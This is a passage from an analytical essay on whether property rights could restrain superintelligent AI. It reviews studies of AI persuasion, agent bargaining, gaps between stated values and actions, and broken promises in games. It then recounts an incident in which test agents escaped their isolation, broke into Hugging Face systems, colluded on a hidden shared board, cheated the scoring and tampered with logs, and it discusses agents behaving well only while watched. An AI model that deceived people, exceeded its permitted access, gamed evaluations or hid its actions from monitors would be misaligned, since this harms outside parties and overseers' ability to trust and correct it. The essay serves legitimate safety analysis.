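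The subjects in these experiments were of roughly equal ability, played for small sums, and had something to offer one another. If the superintelligence took the landowner's river, she would be free to take something from it in return, but she would have no means of doing so.

### Arguing with an AI for fourteen minutes

The experiments closest to the landowner's situation let AI systems try to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner who tried to raise their rating, and then rated it again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about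 a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose which proposals to argue about, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Among the 275 people who tried to persuade others in the first two experiments, the best had an estimated effect four points below the AI average.

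The AI seems to have been more persuasive mostly because it wrote more. It wrote 294-word replies in less than a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and length, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across humans and AIs, groups that made more claims were more persuasive.

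The truth of the claims mattered much less. Participants who felt that their partner had made things up were hardly more likely than others to have had a partner who did, so a landowner could not rely on her own sense of who was honest. Most of these conversations would count as ordinary persuasion, but they suggest that a persuader who didn't care about the truth would lose little by it.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

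Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. When participants in the fourth experiment got another chance to give to the charity about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers showed a lasting effect. This supports a long cooling-off period for sales of land, provided the buyer has no contact with the seller during it. Without one, the effect would fade only after the sale was final, just as participants who had given away their first bonus did not get it back.

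These experiments don't show how easily an AI could talk the landowner out of her upland. She would have far more than a pound at stake, whereas the participants were volunteers chatting with a stranger about policy. Friends or an adviser she already trusted might also counter the AI's influence better than the debaters did. But the experiments left out much of what she has reason to fear. The AIs did not have a year to choose participants' news and company, and they relied on supplying information rather than searching for each person's particular weakness. A rule limiting the length and speed of a buyer's messages would have removed the AIs' lead in these experiments, but it might do little against an agent that needed only one well-chosen photograph.

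### Hiring the weaker bargainer

The landowner might have her own AI negotiate for her, in which case its quality would matter. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried this with 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what price. Each person then got a 100-dollar budget and an AI agent that traded for them without consulting them again. In the market whose deals people carried out, the agents made 186 trades worth just over 4,000 dollars.

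Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not know about the difference.

People represented by the smaller model, Haiku, did worse both as sellers and as buyers. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so the difference was roughly an eighth of the price in either role. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one case, the same owner sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

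People hardly noticed the difference, rating deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Anthropic also asked them to rank the outcomes of all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus outcome and 11 preferred the Haiku outcome. Tossing a coin 28 times would give a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

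They had little basis for judging their deals. Someone who gets 38 dollars for a broken bike sees a plausible price and doesn't know that another agent would have got 65. The landowner would have the same difficulty with a rent of 60,000 dollars. She could compare it with the 20,000 her sheep bring in, but not with what a better negotiator would have got.

Telling a weak agent to bargain aggressively did not make up for its weakness. Participants who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less and were no more likely to sell. They sold for about six dollars more, but mainly because their initial asking prices were higher.

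The market was friendly, and the traders were colleagues who had volunteered. Any agent could refuse a deal, so having a weak agent cost an owner part of her gain from trading but did not put the rest of her property at risk. The two models also came from the same company and generation. The gap between them cost people an eighth of the price, which does not show what a much larger gap would cost. However, people are unlikely to notice a larger loss more easily if they still have nothing to compare it with.

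### Stated values, announcements and choices

If people cannot tell how well an agent has treated them, they might ask it what it values. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested this approach on seven language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They asked each model whether it agreed with 56 human values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings, each combining a country with a topic. They then had the model choose between two descriptions of behaviour, one expressing the value and one rejecting it.

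Each model's stated values conflicted with its choices in 14 to 19 per cent of the 7,392 cases. In one case, a model rejected social power in Indian workplaces, then chose the description of someone who makes decisions for the team and enforces the deadlines. The answers still matched more often than they would have by chance. If three-quarters of the answers in each task were "agree", unrelated answers would match about 62 per cent of the time. The models' statements therefore carried some information about their choices, but a title to land that failed in one case out of six would be too unreliable to accept. The models only chose between written descriptions, so the mismatch rate may be quite different when an agent can act.

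Reasoning before answering did not reliably bring models' advice closer to the values they endorsed. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) wrote 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice, then scored how well the values each model endorsed matched those its advice expressed. Random answers scored about 0.3. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.45 when it replied at once and 0.42 when it reasoned in writing first. On a smaller set, reasoning lowered the score for three models and raised it for a fourth. Correcting the finished advice improved the match more than correcting the reasoning did. An inspector who read only an agent's reasoning might therefore approve of an agent whose conduct was worse. However, another AI scored the advice, and its judgements agreed only moderately well with people's.

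A lease depends partly on the parties keeping their word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in a series of games in which each player announces a move and then chooses one in private. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of cases, and in most of these their written reasoning showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, and breaking one carried no penalty. People who bluff at cards under similar rules may still be honest tenants, so these results may not show whether the models would keep an agreement such as a lease.

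In a later study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let three models write their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds and could rate each other's trustworthiness after each one. No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word in all 1,000 of its choices in a game where everyone's reward depends on whoever tries least, so misleading the others mostly hurts oneself. It broke its announcements 61.9 per cent of the time in another game, where one player has to bear a loss or all of them suffer a larger one, so each hopes that somebody else will step forward. The other two models varied even more, with one ranging from 10 to 99 per cent.

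Agents sometimes broke fewer announcements as they gained experience. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, every Claude agent broke its announcement in the first round, but only 6 per cent did so in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12 and 28 per cent. In the game that needed a volunteer, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10 per cent to more than 30. Some broken announcements helped the group. In the restaurant game, the Llama agents kept announcing an expensive meal and ordering a cheap one, which left all five better off.

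The model had usually planned its breaches in advance. In the games where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90 per cent of the breaches appeared beforehand in the agent's private plan. A landowner who could read such plans would get useful warning, unless the agent learned to leave its intended breaches out of them.

Shi and colleagues also mixed different models in one group. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as mere talk, which led to gaps in their winnings. The gaps appeared in the first round and remained after the tenth, even though the models kept the same partners and had a record of every broken announcement.

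These results fit the economic account better than the hope that these models already value promises for their own sake. The models tended to keep an announcement when breaking it would leave them worse off, and to break it otherwise. But the games may have cued them to play to win. Even if a model kept its word in every round of one game, the landowner would have little assurance about how it would act in another situation with different payoffs.

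### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents entered systems without permission and without anyone asking them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and entered parts of OpenAI's own research systems, then Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents also reached systems belonging to other outside parties, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

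The research organisation METR investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so they were apparently not after Hugging Face's property as such. A superintelligence that wants the upland's river would likewise have nothing against the landowner. The break-in at least shows that an agent with a narrow task can treat a stranger's boundary as an obstacle.

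Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI understood that its own agents were responsible. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its agents only on 20 July and made this public the next day (OpenAI, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison, who reconstructed the sequence from a conference talk, writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the access credentials involved, Hugging Face had already done so.

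According to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), OpenAI says the behaviour began more than two months before the Hugging Face break-in. Axios reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings during that time.

Nine days after the attack began, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible. That is fast compared with a court, but an agent running at 1,000 times human speed would experience nine days as about 25 years.

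### What the sanctions did

Hugging Face responded by shutting the agents out. OpenAI responded later, mostly with stronger barriers. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists tighter network controls, more confined test environments, closer monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and changes to how the models are trained. The case shows that humans can still stop present agents once they know what the agents are doing, but it provides little evidence about whether the threat of a sanction can deter them.

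Thompson's superintelligence holds back because it fears punishment, but the agents at Hugging Face had no savings that a court could seize. Losing a credential would matter to them only if they still needed it, and an agent whose run ends with the test anyway has little to fear from being switched off. Retraining gives the next agent a different character more than it punishes the one that broke in. Assadi wants AIs to own property partly so that they have something to lose. The break-in is consistent with his reasoning, but no comparable group of agents with savings took the same test.

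OpenAI bore some of the consequences, since it had to explain itself in public and rebuild its defences. Consequences like these give a company a reason to supervise its agents. Making owners bear them is a reasonable way to protect people from agents that someone owns and can control, but it doesn't protect the landowner from a superintelligence that has no owner.

OpenAI also argues that the guardrails on its public products, which were missing here, would have recognised the incident as unsafe. If so, they might well have prevented it. But OpenAI is judging its own product, and the agents had already got past other controls that should have held them. Even if OpenAI is right, the public versions behave well as much because of their guardrails as because of any respect for other people's systems.

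The number of agents involved is a problem for anyone who hopes that AIs will police each other. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but METR found that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had worked out a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring accept it, and some tried to tamper with the logs.

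At least one agent refused to take part. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong version of the summary, it worked out what another agent was probably doing and called it malicious. Its refusal did not stop the others. These agents came from one developer and were taking the same test, so they had more reason to cooperate than AIs with different owners and competing interests. Assadi and Sekatskaya both rely on such differences. But the agents got round their isolation without the mind-reading that Yudkowsky and Soares expect of more advanced AIs.

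Three outside investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for only six days in total. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier warnings. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its report says so. One reader on LessWrong objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent inquiry, and wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that American officials have after a plane crash. If people already have to negotiate with a developer to find out what its agents did, they would be in an even weaker position with agents that decided what to disclose.

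### Good behaviour under supervision

Most AI agents have never broken into anything, as far as anyone knows. How much that should reassure the landowner depends on why they behave. Suppose she thinks an agent is equally likely to respect property for its own sake or only because it fears getting caught. An agent that only fears getting caught would occasionally misjudge its chances and steal. If it did so at one opportunity in 100 while people were watching, it would have a 37 per cent chance of stealing nothing in 100 opportunities. A clean record over 100 such opportunities should therefore raise her confidence that the agent respects property for its own sake from 50 to 73 per cent.

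If the agent is better at telling when people are watching and slips only once in 10,000 opportunities, the same clean record raises her confidence to just over 50 per cent. She would have to watch 10,000 opportunities to reach 73 per cent. A more capable agent would probably make fewer such mistakes, so she would learn less from its good behaviour under supervision.

A researcher could learn more by testing agents that believe nobody is watching or that nobody can punish them. Researchers can often hide such tests from present AIs, but a superintelligence might see through every one. It would also know, as no present system could, whether humans were still able to stop it. When nothing protected property in Kimbrough's experiments, people were more inventive and cooperative than his software agents had predicted, but this gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to depart from predictions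 in the same direction.
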